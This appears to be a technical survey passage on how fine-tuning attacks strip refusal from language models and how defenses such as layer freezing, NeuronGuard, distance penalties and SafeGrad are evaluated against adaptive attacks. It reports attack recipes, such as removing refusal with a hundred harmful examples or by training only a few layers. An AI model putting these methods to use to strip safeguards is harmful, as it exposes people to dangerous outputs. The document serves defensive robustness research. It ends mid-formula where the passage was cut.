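# Adaptive fine-tuning attacks on localized safety anchors, and how durability is evaluated

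## Safety anchors and why fine-tuning is used to test them

A localized safety anchor is a constraint on how a language model may change during further training. Researchers first identify a part of the model on which its safe behavior seems to depend, such as a group of neurons, a run of layers or a direction in its internal activity. They then keep that part, or its output, close to its original state during the further training, hoping that the safe behavior survives. They are trying to defend against harmful fine-tuning, in which someone takes a model that its developer has made safe and trains it on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

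### Refusal and its removal

A language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This does not teach it to refuse requests for help with a crime, so developers train it to do so afterwards. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of safety training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Another widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for responses that people prefer.

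Refusal means declining to fulfil a harmful request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct for an article falsely accusing a US president of heroin addiction. The model replied that it could not defame anyone and offered to help with something else. Most studies of anchors measure safety by refusal, which is only part of what one might want from a safe model. Models can also refuse innocent questions needlessly, which Xue and colleagues trace to harmless wording that the model has come to associate with refusing.

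Fine-tuning can undo safety training cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then responded to nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds absent from the ten examples. The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 used at most a hundred examples, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with no harmful content also eroded safety, though less.

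GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete (OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set its shutdown for October 23, 2026), but later models share the weakness. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including Gemini and GPT models, without harmful training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, attacked six open models that had refused at least 91% of harmful test prompts. After training on a hundred harmful examples (the "dose" of the attack), none refused more than 6%.

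### What fine-tuning changes

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what it outputs. They are grouped into layers, which process text in turn. Llama-3.1-8B, which is often used in these experiments, has 32 layers. Between layers, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that successive layers use and add to. The final hidden state determines which token is likely to come next.

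Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that makes the desired responses more probable. Qi and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

where each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u and a target response a. The sum is the loss. The formula is the same for a customer building a tutoring program and for an attacker; only the target responses differ.

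A computer lowers the loss in many small gradient steps. At each step, it takes a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it a little. The learning rate scales the size of the move. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into moves. AdamW, the common choice, also takes earlier gradients into account. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

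Many attackers and customers do not train all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices for each one, whose product is added to the original. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for the same matrix holds about 131,000. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have.

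In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) mostly trained on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, in batches of 32 for 20 epochs, with rank-16 LoRA, AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001. That comes to a little over 600 gradient steps. An attacker could change any of these settings.

### Three ways to find where a behavior sits

The most direct way to locate a behavior in a model is to remove part of the model and see whether the behavior disappears. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama-2 chat models by how much deleting each would change the loss on refusals, and separately on ordinary instructions. They then deleted the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3% of the weights took the 7-billion-parameter model from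 refusing essentially all harmful requests to refusing almost none, while its average accuracy on general tests, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5. When they instead deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35, apparently because the model needs many of the same weights to write sensible text at all.

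Arditi and colleagues removed a direction instead. They averaged the hidden states that a model produces on harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference, a vector r. With r̂ as r scaled to length one, they replaced every hidden state x by

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

which deletes whatever part of x points along r. In 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, this sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests. Adding r had the opposite effect: Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

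Refusal now appears to involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, any of which can control refusal.

Removing the component shows that the current model needs it to refuse. Using it as an anchor assumes that the model will keep refusing as long as the component stays unchanged. The removal result doesn't establish this, because refusal may also depend on other parts of the model.

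Linear probes are used to analyze a model's internal values without changing the model. Researchers record hidden states, or the outputs of smaller components, for harmful and harmless prompts, then fit a weighted sum of these values to distinguish the two groups. Wei and colleagues probed Llama-2's attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, and found that more than half of the heads gave an accuracy above 0.95. However, deleting the best-scoring heads consistently isolated safety less well than their method of subtracting scores.

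Lee and colleagues fitted a probe on the original model and applied it, unchanged, to the same model after an attack. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored between 0.892 and 0.997, where 1 means it ranked every harmful prompt above every benign one and 0.5 means guessing. So a model that no longer refuses still carries information that distinguishes the requests it used to refuse. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because probes fitted to base models with no safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained descendants, and a classifier that looked only at which words a prompt contained reached about 0.84. A probe establishes that information is present somewhere in the model, but not whether the model uses it to refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) likewise separates recognizing harm from acting on that recognition.

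Activation patching comes closer to testing whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Lee and colleagues ran the original and attacked models on identical text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the attacked model's hidden states with the original's, both while it read the prompt and at every token it generated. Patching a shallow layer had little effect, but at some depth refusal returned abruptly. They define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer at which refusal reaches at least half the level restored by patching the last layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was layer 15 in one set of runs and 17 in another. Hidden states from an unrelated benign prompt restored almost no refusal, so the effect depends on the content of the patch.

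This result shows that the upper layers can still produce a refusal if they receive the right input, even though the attack changed them too. It suggests that the layers up to the transition depth are the ones to protect. But the patch transplants the entire hidden state, which carries everything the original model has computed up to that layer, rather than an isolated safety signal. The result also comes from one finished attack, in which the attacker was free to change any layer.

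### From a location to an anchor

All three methods invite the same defense, which Lee and colleagues sum up as "protecting the place that was found". The bluntest way to protect it is to freeze the relevant weights, so that gradient steps skip them. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes that this limits how well the model can adapt to new work. A softer anchor adds a penalty to the loss. Lu and colleagues use

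$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$$

where the second term measures how far the model's final hidden states on a few harmful queries have drifted from the original model's, and λ sets the price of drifting. Other methods let the training run and then repair the weights.

Early results gave reasons for doubt. Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical neurons they had found, but this protected the model only against slight fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also cite a precedent from research on factual knowledge. In 2023, Hase and colleagues showed that the layer where a form of patching locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it.

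Fine-tuning is a good test of an anchor partly because it is the threat itself and partly because it works as a search. Each gradient step changes whichever trainable weights will lower the loss. If there is a way to make the model comply with harmful requests without changing the anchored part, training may well find it, even if nobody planned it. A run that fails to find one is weaker evidence, because another with more data, more steps or a different learning rate may succeed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method for preserving the internal representations behind refusal and tests it with ten harmful examples. That is a reasonable check on fragility, but it doesn't show whether the method would withstand a hundred.

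*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) uses "anchoring" much more broadly, for any defense that makes training on harmful data ineffective. It contrasts this with self-destruction, where the training works but wrecks the model's general abilities. The paper classes twelve of fifteen recent defenses as anchoring, but several of the twelve do not hold a located part of the model in place. RepNoise, for example, pushes the model's activations on harmful responses toward random noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks before release. Research on these methods helps show how durable a safeguard is, meaning how far it survives later changes to the weights, but offers little evidence about whether anyone has found the right place to protect.

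### Who runs the training

Whether an anchor is a defense depends on who controls the training run, and the literature is often vague about this. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model. *Antibody* (2026) specifies that the provider has full control of training and that the attacker can influence it only through the dataset. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could choose was the number of epochs. A provider in this position can freeze layers, add a penalty or repair the model before the customer uses it, so even an attacker who knows all about the anchor may be unable to remove it.

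Once a model's weights are released, the developer no longer controls how it is fine-tuned. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the commercial appeal of such models, which organizations can fine-tune on their own data and run on infrastructure they control. Attackers have the same freedom. In the setting that Zloczower and colleagues consider, the attacker chooses the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. The attacker can therefore train layers that the developer meant to keep frozen and omit any penalty term. Anchors that depend on frozen layers or penalty terms can still help an honest user who wants to keep a model's refusals while adapting it. To protect against an attacker, the developer has to build the protection into the weights before release, and even then cannot enforce it afterwards.

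Antibody hardens the model before fine-tuning and also reweights the customer's examples during it. Zloczower and colleagues point out that only the hardening carries over to released weights. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study a hybrid in which the developer releases most weights but shields a small safety component, for instance by encryption. They exclude attackers who delete or bypass that component, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, so the protection depends on that assumption being correct.

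Commercial access to fine-tuning is also changing. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, warned in a policy brief that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. OpenAI has since closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a service that trains LoRA adapters on the company's own computers but lets users control both the algorithms and the data. Such a company could still refuse to train certain layers, but it would find it harder to impose a training penalty on customers who choose the training method themselves.

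Lee and colleagues test freezing on models that anyone can download, but they assume a provider who enforces the freeze. This assumption favors the defense, so a failure under it also counts against using the same freeze on released weights. A success would not carry over to released weights, because an attacker who holds the weights can unfreeze them.

An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned by someone who knows the anchor is there, tests whether an enforced anchor holds. If the anchor fails, the researchers may have been wrong about where refusal is located, or they may have been right about the location but wrong to think that protecting it would be enough.

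## Freezing the neurons or layers where safety was found

The simplest anchor is to freeze safety-related weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-chat, choosing which weights to freeze with the same scores they had earlier used to choose which to delete.

### Freezing individual weights

The score of a single weight on an example x is

$$I(W_{ij},x)=\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\right|$$

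which estimates how much the loss on x would change if the weight were zero. A large weight scores low if the loss hardly depends on it, and a sensitive weight scores low if it is already close to zero. Wei and colleagues averaged the scores over two datasets. One held the model's own refusals of 420 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. The other held ordinary instructions and answers, with anything safety-related filtered out. (They call each scored weight a "neuron", a word that more often means a unit with thousands of weights.)

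To separate refusal from general ability, they subtracted one set of weights from another:

$$S(p,q)=S^{s}(q)-S^{u}(p)$$

Here S^s(q) contains the top q% of weights in each row of a matrix by safety score, and S^u(p) contains the top p% by score on ordinary instructions. The best values of p and q were around 5. In a row of 4,096 weights, this means taking the 205 that matter most for refusals and dropping any that are also among the 205 that matter most for ordinary instructions. This selected fewer than 3% of the model's weights.

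In the freezing test, the model was trained on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions, while the weights with the highest safety scores were frozen. Up to 67% of the model was frozen, far more than the 3% whose deletion had been enough to stop refusals. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse after this training.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
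|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues count the freeze as effective only with ten examples and more than half of the weights frozen. Even that result is hard to interpret, because freezing two thirds of a model's weights leaves it less room to change in any respect. Refusal might have survived equally well if the frozen weights had been chosen at random. The table can't rule this out because it has no matched control, a run that constrains the model just as much but in a place not identified as safety-related.

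Refusal collapsed in this experiment even though the training data were harmless and nobody was attacking the freeze or the model. Wei and colleagues suggest, borrowing a hypothesis from other researchers, that fine-tuning creates new pathways through the trainable weights that bypass the original refusal mechanism and leave it intact. Bypassing it would be easy because the mechanism occupies so little of the model. The results fit this hypothesis, but they also fit another explanation, that refusal had always depended on many other weights and the training damaged those. The freezing test can't distinguish the two because it recorded only whether the model refused.

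### Freezing a band of layers

If fine-tuning can create new routes around scattered frozen weights, freezing whole layers might leave fewer of them. Some would remain, because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so information can bypass a frozen layer and reach trainable layers above it.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known defense of this kind, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that a few adjacent layers in the middle of the model are mainly responsible for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones.

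Their search for these layers has two stages, which Baek sets out in slides on the paper. They start by comparing the hidden states that pairs of prompts produce at each layer, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. Some pairs contain two normal prompts and others a normal and a malicious one. In the early layers both kinds of pair look about equally similar. In the middle a gap opens between them. The base models, before safety training, show no comparable gap, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that safety training created these layers. (They could not make this comparison for Microsoft's Phi-3, whose base version is not public.)

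The gap locates the safety layers only roughly. To find the edges, they multiply the weights of a candidate range of layers by a factor greater than one and count how often the model refuses harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Amplifying layers that matter for safety makes these needless refusals more common. They then widen the range one layer at a time. When the range includes a layer that matters little for safety, amplifying it dilutes the contribution of the others and needless refusals fall, which marks the edge. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the search identified layers 6 to 12, counting from zero.

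SPPFT then trains every weight except those in the chosen band, whose gradients it sets to zero. Li and colleagues report that this largely preserves safety, performs about as well on the task as full fine-tuning, and uses less computation.

Accounts differ on how harmful the training data in the SPPFT evaluation were. Lee and colleagues describe ordinary instructions and backdoor data, meaning examples that teach a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Baek's slides list both of these, plus an "implicit attack" and a harmful-data attack. If the slides are right, the evaluation did include openly harmful examples. But neither account mentions an attacker who knew about the frozen band and chose the attack accordingly.

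### Finding where refusal returns

Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing under harsher conditions. They used six models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B-DPO (the same base model with different later training), OLMo-2 in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They excluded Mistral-7B-Instruct because it refused fewer than a fifth of the harmful test requests before any attack, so an attack would have had almost no refusals to remove. The main attack was three epochs of LoRA training on 100 harmful prompts and responses from a public dataset. They ran it three times on each model with different random seeds, which changed the examples drawn, their order and the adapter's starting values.

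They chose which layers to freeze using a form of activation patching they call lockstep. For each token, they copy hidden states from the original model into the attacked model, whose upper layers then produce the token. Both models receive that token before the next patch. Otherwise, the original model might begin to refuse while the attacked one began to comply, and the copied states would belong to a different response.

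The attack's changes above the patched layer are enough by themselves to stop the model refusing if it still doesn't refuse after the patch, but not if refusal returns.

On Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of prompts, while patching layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%. Patching the last layer, which gives the ceiling, restored it only slightly more often. In a control, the patched hidden states came from a different harmful prompt. Around layers 18 to 23, these restored refusal about half as often as states from the matching prompt, but at layer 27 they worked just as well. So the effect still depends partly on the particular request in the middle of the model, but near the top the state from any harmful request seems to work.

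Each model's transition depth then set its freeze boundary. This depth ranged from about halfway up in the OLMo-2 models to about four fifths of the way up in Yi-1.5-9B.

### Repeating the attack with those layers frozen

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the transition depth and reran the attack on the layers above. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top of the model instead. The table shows how often each model refused AdvBench requests, as a range over the three runs. "Attack" means the attack with nothing frozen.

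| Model | Frozen layers | Before attack | Attack | Attack with freeze | Attack with matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% |
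| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

At this dose, the freeze preserved almost no refusal on any of the six models. On Yi, it covered five sixths of the layers, and training the remaining eight was enough to remove nearly all refusal. Freezing the located region did no better than freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere, and on OLMo-2-7B and Qwen it did slightly worse. The freeze did affect the content of responses somewhat, since Llama-Guard, a harm classifier, labeled fewer of them unsafe than after the unrestricted attack. With only five harmful examples, freezing also kept Llama's refusal near its original level.

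Misplaced boundaries could partly explain why freezing failed on two of the six models, OLMo-2-7B and Yi. Lee and colleagues set the boundaries from an earlier set of runs, and in some of the unrestricted runs they used for comparison on these two models, the transition came one or two layers above the frozen region. On the other four models, the frozen region reached at least as high as the transition in every comparison run, and freezing failed just as completely.

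Another possible objection is that the attack used LoRA, whereas SPPFT is a method for full fine-tuning, and low-rank updates might behave differently. A repeat of the Llama experiment therefore used full fine-tuning and zeroed the gradients of layers 0 to 17. Refusal again fell to between 0% and 1%. The model learned the harmful examples about as well with the freeze as without it, with a final loss of 0.14 to 0.16 compared with 0.13 to 0.17. Freezing the same number of later layers, 14 to 31, left the model much worse at reproducing those examples, with a loss of 0.39 to 0.42, yet refusal still fell to zero. An attack can evidently remove refusal without the model learning the attack data well, so a defense that only makes those data harder to learn may not preserve refusal.

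They also tested SPPFT in its intended setting, using full fine-tuning and the layer bands that Li and colleagues had published for four models. For the matched control in this test, they froze a band of the same width higher in the model.

| Model | Published band | Before attack | Attack | Attack with published band frozen | Attack with matched band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
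| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The published band seems to have an effect only on Gemma, the smallest model. The gain is small, and in one of the three runs the matched band preserved more refusal than the published one. The results that Li and colleagues reported therefore don't carry over to direct training on a hundred harmful examples, though this doesn't contradict their results on the data they used.

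Lee and colleagues call their attack on the freeze adaptive because the attacker knows which layers are frozen and trains the others. The adaptation is slight, since the examples, number of epochs and other settings did not change. If the provider had applied the freeze silently, an attacker unaware of it would have got the same result. The failures are more telling because the attack took no ingenuity, but a freeze that survives it has passed only a mild test.

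### Where the damage goes

Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the attack, and applied lockstep patching to the resulting model. The transition had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

Part of this shift is unavoidable. The attacked model is identical to the original below the frozen boundary, so a patch there changes nothing. If the attack has removed refusal, the layer at which refusal returns must lie above the boundary, so finding it above layer 17 is not informative in itself. The useful evidence is how far above the boundary that layer lies and what happens when the boundary is lower, so they varied the boundary, with three runs at each setting.

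| Frozen layers | Transition depth in the three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

With only the bottom six layers frozen, the transition stayed where it had been, so the damage does not simply pile up just above the boundary. When the boundary reached layer 11, close to the original transition, the results became unstable, and patching layer 15 restored between 5% and 67% of refusals. When the frozen layers covered the transition, the jump was large. Patching any of the five layers above the boundary then recovered at most 11% of the possible range. If the attack had squeezed the same kind of change into the next available layers, patching layer 20 or so should have brought refusal back.

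In the unrestricted attack, the changes to the upper layers could not stop the model from refusing when the hidden state at layer 15 was intact. Relocation means that, with the lower layers frozen, training produced upper layers that could stop refusal despite the intact state. At higher freezing boundaries, the total update shrank to 0.55 times its size in the unrestricted attack, while the average change to each trainable matrix grew to as much as 1.57 times its unrestricted size.

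Changing the threshold from half the ceiling to a quarter or three quarters left the shallow transitions in place and moved the deepest by at most a layer or so, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the pattern. Patching in the opposite direction gave consistent results. Inserting hidden states from the attacked, partly frozen model into the original one reduced refusal from about 94% to zero at layers 28, 30 and 31, while states from a model with comparable harmless training left refusal at 70% to 85%.

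The evidence for relocation is considerably thinner on the other five models, each of which Lee and colleagues tested at a single boundary.

| Model | Frozen up to layer | Transition without freeze | Transition with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 39 | 36–40 | 43 |

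On Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, the transition moved to the second trainable layer, only slightly further than it had to. On Llama-3.1-8B, it moved ten layers or more beyond the boundary. Tulu has the same architecture and base model as Llama-3.1-8B, so neither can explain the size of that jump. All six models lost their refusals through layers above the boundary, which is what matters to a defender. A long move to a quite different part of the network has so far been found in only one model, with one training objective and one source of harmful examples.

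### Attacks through a few layers

A defender could freeze more layers. Lee and colleagues froze nearly all of them, leaving the attacker only four, then two, then one.

The attack succeeded on every model with only the bottom four layers trainable. Refusal fell to between 0% and 32%, and Llama-Guard rated 50% to 95% of responses unsafe. This is a problem for any defense that protects a band of middle layers. All the bands published for SPPFT leave at least the bottom six layers trainable. Lee and colleagues ran the four-layer attack on different models, but nothing suggests that the models in the SPPFT study would resist it.

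Training only the top four layers removed refusal on five of the six models, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57% to 69% of requests. Training only the top layer reduced refusal to 11% or less on Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. On Llama, this removed nearly all explicit refusals with 31 of the 32 layers frozen, though Llama-Guard rated only about half of the responses unsafe.

The two OLMo-2 models behaved differently. With the top two layers left trainable, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 33% to 50% of harmful requests and the larger model refused 71% to 78%. With only the top layer trainable, they refused 66% to 73% and 90% to 96%, respectively. Llama-Guard found no unsafe responses in any of the three runs of the larger model with one trainable layer, which was true of no other freeze in the study at a hundred examples.

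These exceptions count against any general claim that freezing cannot work. The small number of weights the attacker could train does not fully explain them, because both OLMo-2 models did worse when Lee and colleagues left the same number of layers trainable at the bottom instead of the top. With two trainable layers at the bottom, refusal on the 13-billion-parameter model was at most 3%, compared with more than 70% with two at the top. Position did not matter in this way for the wider freezes.

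It is unclear why OLMo-2 differs. The larger model may be harder to attack, since five or ten harmful examples did not remove its refusals even with nothing frozen. It also faced only the standard attack. An attacker confined to one layer would have reason to train for longer or use more data, which might or might not work. Leaving only one layer in forty trainable also has a practical drawback, because it gives a provider's honest customers very little to adapt. Such a provider would benefit most from a freeze that withstands the attack while leaving half the model trainable, but none of the six models showed this result at this dose.

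### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If an attacker can get around a small protected region, a developer might try to enlarge the region that refusal depends on. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a model to refuse even without the neurons that currently matter most for refusal. A neuron here is one entry in a layer's internal activity, not a single weight.

While the developer fine-tunes the model for some ordinary task, NeuronGuard fits a linear classifier at each layer that separates harmful from benign prompts. It takes the 5% of neurons with the largest weights toward "harmful" and sets them to zero in an extra pass through the model. The training objective then includes

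$$L_{\text{safe}}=L_{\text{ref}}+L_{\text{ref}}^{\text{abl}}+L_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term rewards refusing harmful requests with all neurons active, and the second rewards refusing them with the selected neurons set to zero. The third penalizes differences between the model's output distributions in the two passes. Since the zeroed neurons cannot contribute to the refusal, the remaining neurons have to learn to produce it. Every 200 steps, NeuronGuard refits the classifiers and selects a new set of neurons, so the ones that have taken over are zeroed next.

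When Gao and colleagues replaced the repeated search with a single selection made in advance, an attack that switches off safety neurons succeeded on 29% of harmful prompts rather than 4%. The same problem may also affect freezing, which depends on a location found before training still being the right one afterwards.

SafeNeuron, an earlier defense, froze the safety neurons during safety training so that the model had to build additional ways of refusing in the remaining weights. Training can find routes around frozen components, which helps fine-tuning attacks, but SafeNeuron used this effect to spread refusal.

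Gao and colleagues tested NeuronGuard on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B against five jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around refusal without changing the model, and against NeuroStrike, which finds safety neurons and disables them. After the models were trained on sentiment classification, the jailbreaks succeeded on at most 1% of harmful prompts. On Llama, NeuronGuard reduced NeuroStrike's success rate from 89% to 4%, while SafeNeuron reduced it to 22%. Refusal training alone provided much of the protection against jailbreaks, keeping their success rate to 11% or less. But NeuroStrike still succeeded 71% of the time against refusal training alone, and 78% of the time when the zeroed pass was added without the consistency term, so the method needs both the zeroed pass and the consistency term.

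They also built two adaptive attacks for an adversary who knows how NeuronGuard works. One finds and removes safety neurons in five rounds, each time looking for neurons that have taken over from the removed ones. It succeeded on 9% of prompts, compared with 83% for an undefended model. The other uses small neural networks instead of linear classifiers to find neurons that NeuronGuard's search might miss. It succeeded on 5% of prompts.

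None of these eight attacks changes the remaining weights or trains the finished model on harmful examples, even though the paper assumes an attacker who can modify the weights and so could do both. The paper's formal guarantee doesn't cover such fine-tuning either. It shows that NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate, but it assumes that the attacker disturbs only the safety neurons, by a limited amount, and that each one is independently exploitable. Fine-tuning can change any weight with a nonzero gradient, and it changes these weights together.

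Surviving the removal of neurons is therefore weak evidence of surviving harmful fine-tuning. Spare copies of a signal protect well against pruning, which removes signals, but fine-tuning can change how later layers respond to signals that are still there. On the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, the single-layer attack by Lee and colleagues removed refusal while leaving everything below the last layer untouched, so extra copies of the refusal signal in those lower layers might not have helped. A model trained with NeuronGuard could still prove more resistant, as the OLMo-2 models did. Running the same hundred-example attack on one would test this and take little compute.

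## Anchoring distances, directions and hidden states

Other anchors leave all the weights trainable but limit how far the model may move, in which directions, or how much its hidden states may change on harmful requests.

### Limiting the distance

The simplest of these anchors adds a penalty for distance to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

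where θ₀ stands for the original weights. Every direction stays open, provided the total move is short. Lisa, a defense that alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples, includes a term of this kind. It assumes that a model close to a safe model is also safe.

Lu and colleagues tested that assumption on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model with this penalty on 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public question-and-answer dataset, and tracked its harmful score, the percentage of its responses to 1,000 new harmful requests that a classifier labels harmful. Between steps 60 and 600, the score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance from the original weights barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on 500 film-review examples without a penalty moved the weights by more than 2.

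A limit on distance keeps the model within a ball around its starting point, but in a space with millions of dimensions, such a ball can contain very different models. Here the weights reached their final distance early, and training then kept changing them at about that distance until the model complied.

A strong enough penalty would have to block harmful training, since the model could hardly change at all. To be practical, the penalty must also leave room for useful training. The film-review run hints that no λ does both, but it had no penalty, so the weights may have moved further than they needed to. Lu and colleagues report this test for only one value of λ. Lisa itself did little better in their main experiments. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, its harmful score averaged 52 over four tasks, against 71 with no defense.

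### Removing the harmful part of each step

An anchor can restrict the direction of an update instead of its length. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every training step, one on the customer's data and one on a small set of trusted safety examples. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that helps with the customer's task would damage safety. SafeGrad then removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

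$$g'_{\text{user}}=g_{\text{user}}-\frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{align}}$$

Each training step updates the model using g′_user + ρ g_align, so it also includes some safety training. The safety loss uses KL divergence to compare the original and current models' next-token probabilities on the safety examples.

At each step, the projection removes only one direction from the gradient, and the part it removes is very small. When Yi and colleagues trained on purely harmful data, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was −0.16, so the opposing part made up less than 3% of the gradient's squared length. With a quarter of the data harmful, the cosine was −0.05 and the share about 0.25%. The AdamW optimizer also rescales each weight's step separately, so the actual update is no longer exactly at right angles to the safety gradient.

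The safety training in each step may therefore account for much of SafeGrad's effect. The main ablations vary the safety loss, its weight and the number of safety examples, but none removes only the projection. The nearest comparison is with SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data. With 20% of the data harmful, SafeInstr had a harmful score of 32.7, SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal loss 11.7, and SafeGrad with the KL loss 4.4. The projection could explain SafeGrad's lower scores, but so could the weight given to the safety examples, which is much lower in SafeInstr.

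Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 training examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. On Gemma, the harmful score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 over that range, while Lisa's rose from 13 to 45. Accuracy on the customer's task fell by less than a point on average. SafeGrad uses nearly four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, measured as memory multiplied by time.

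None of these attacks used data chosen to avoid the conflict test. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a reason to try that. It selected the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety and fine-tuned models on them. They did less damage than 100 random examples, but harmful requests still succeeded more than 52% of the time in every condition. Refusal can evidently erode with little gradient conflict. The runs did not include SafeGrad's continual safety training, so they weaken the rationale for the projection but do not show that SafeGrad fails.

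### How many directions lead to compliance

Lu and colleagues offer a more general argument against blocking particular directions. In rank-one LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = BA^{\top}$$

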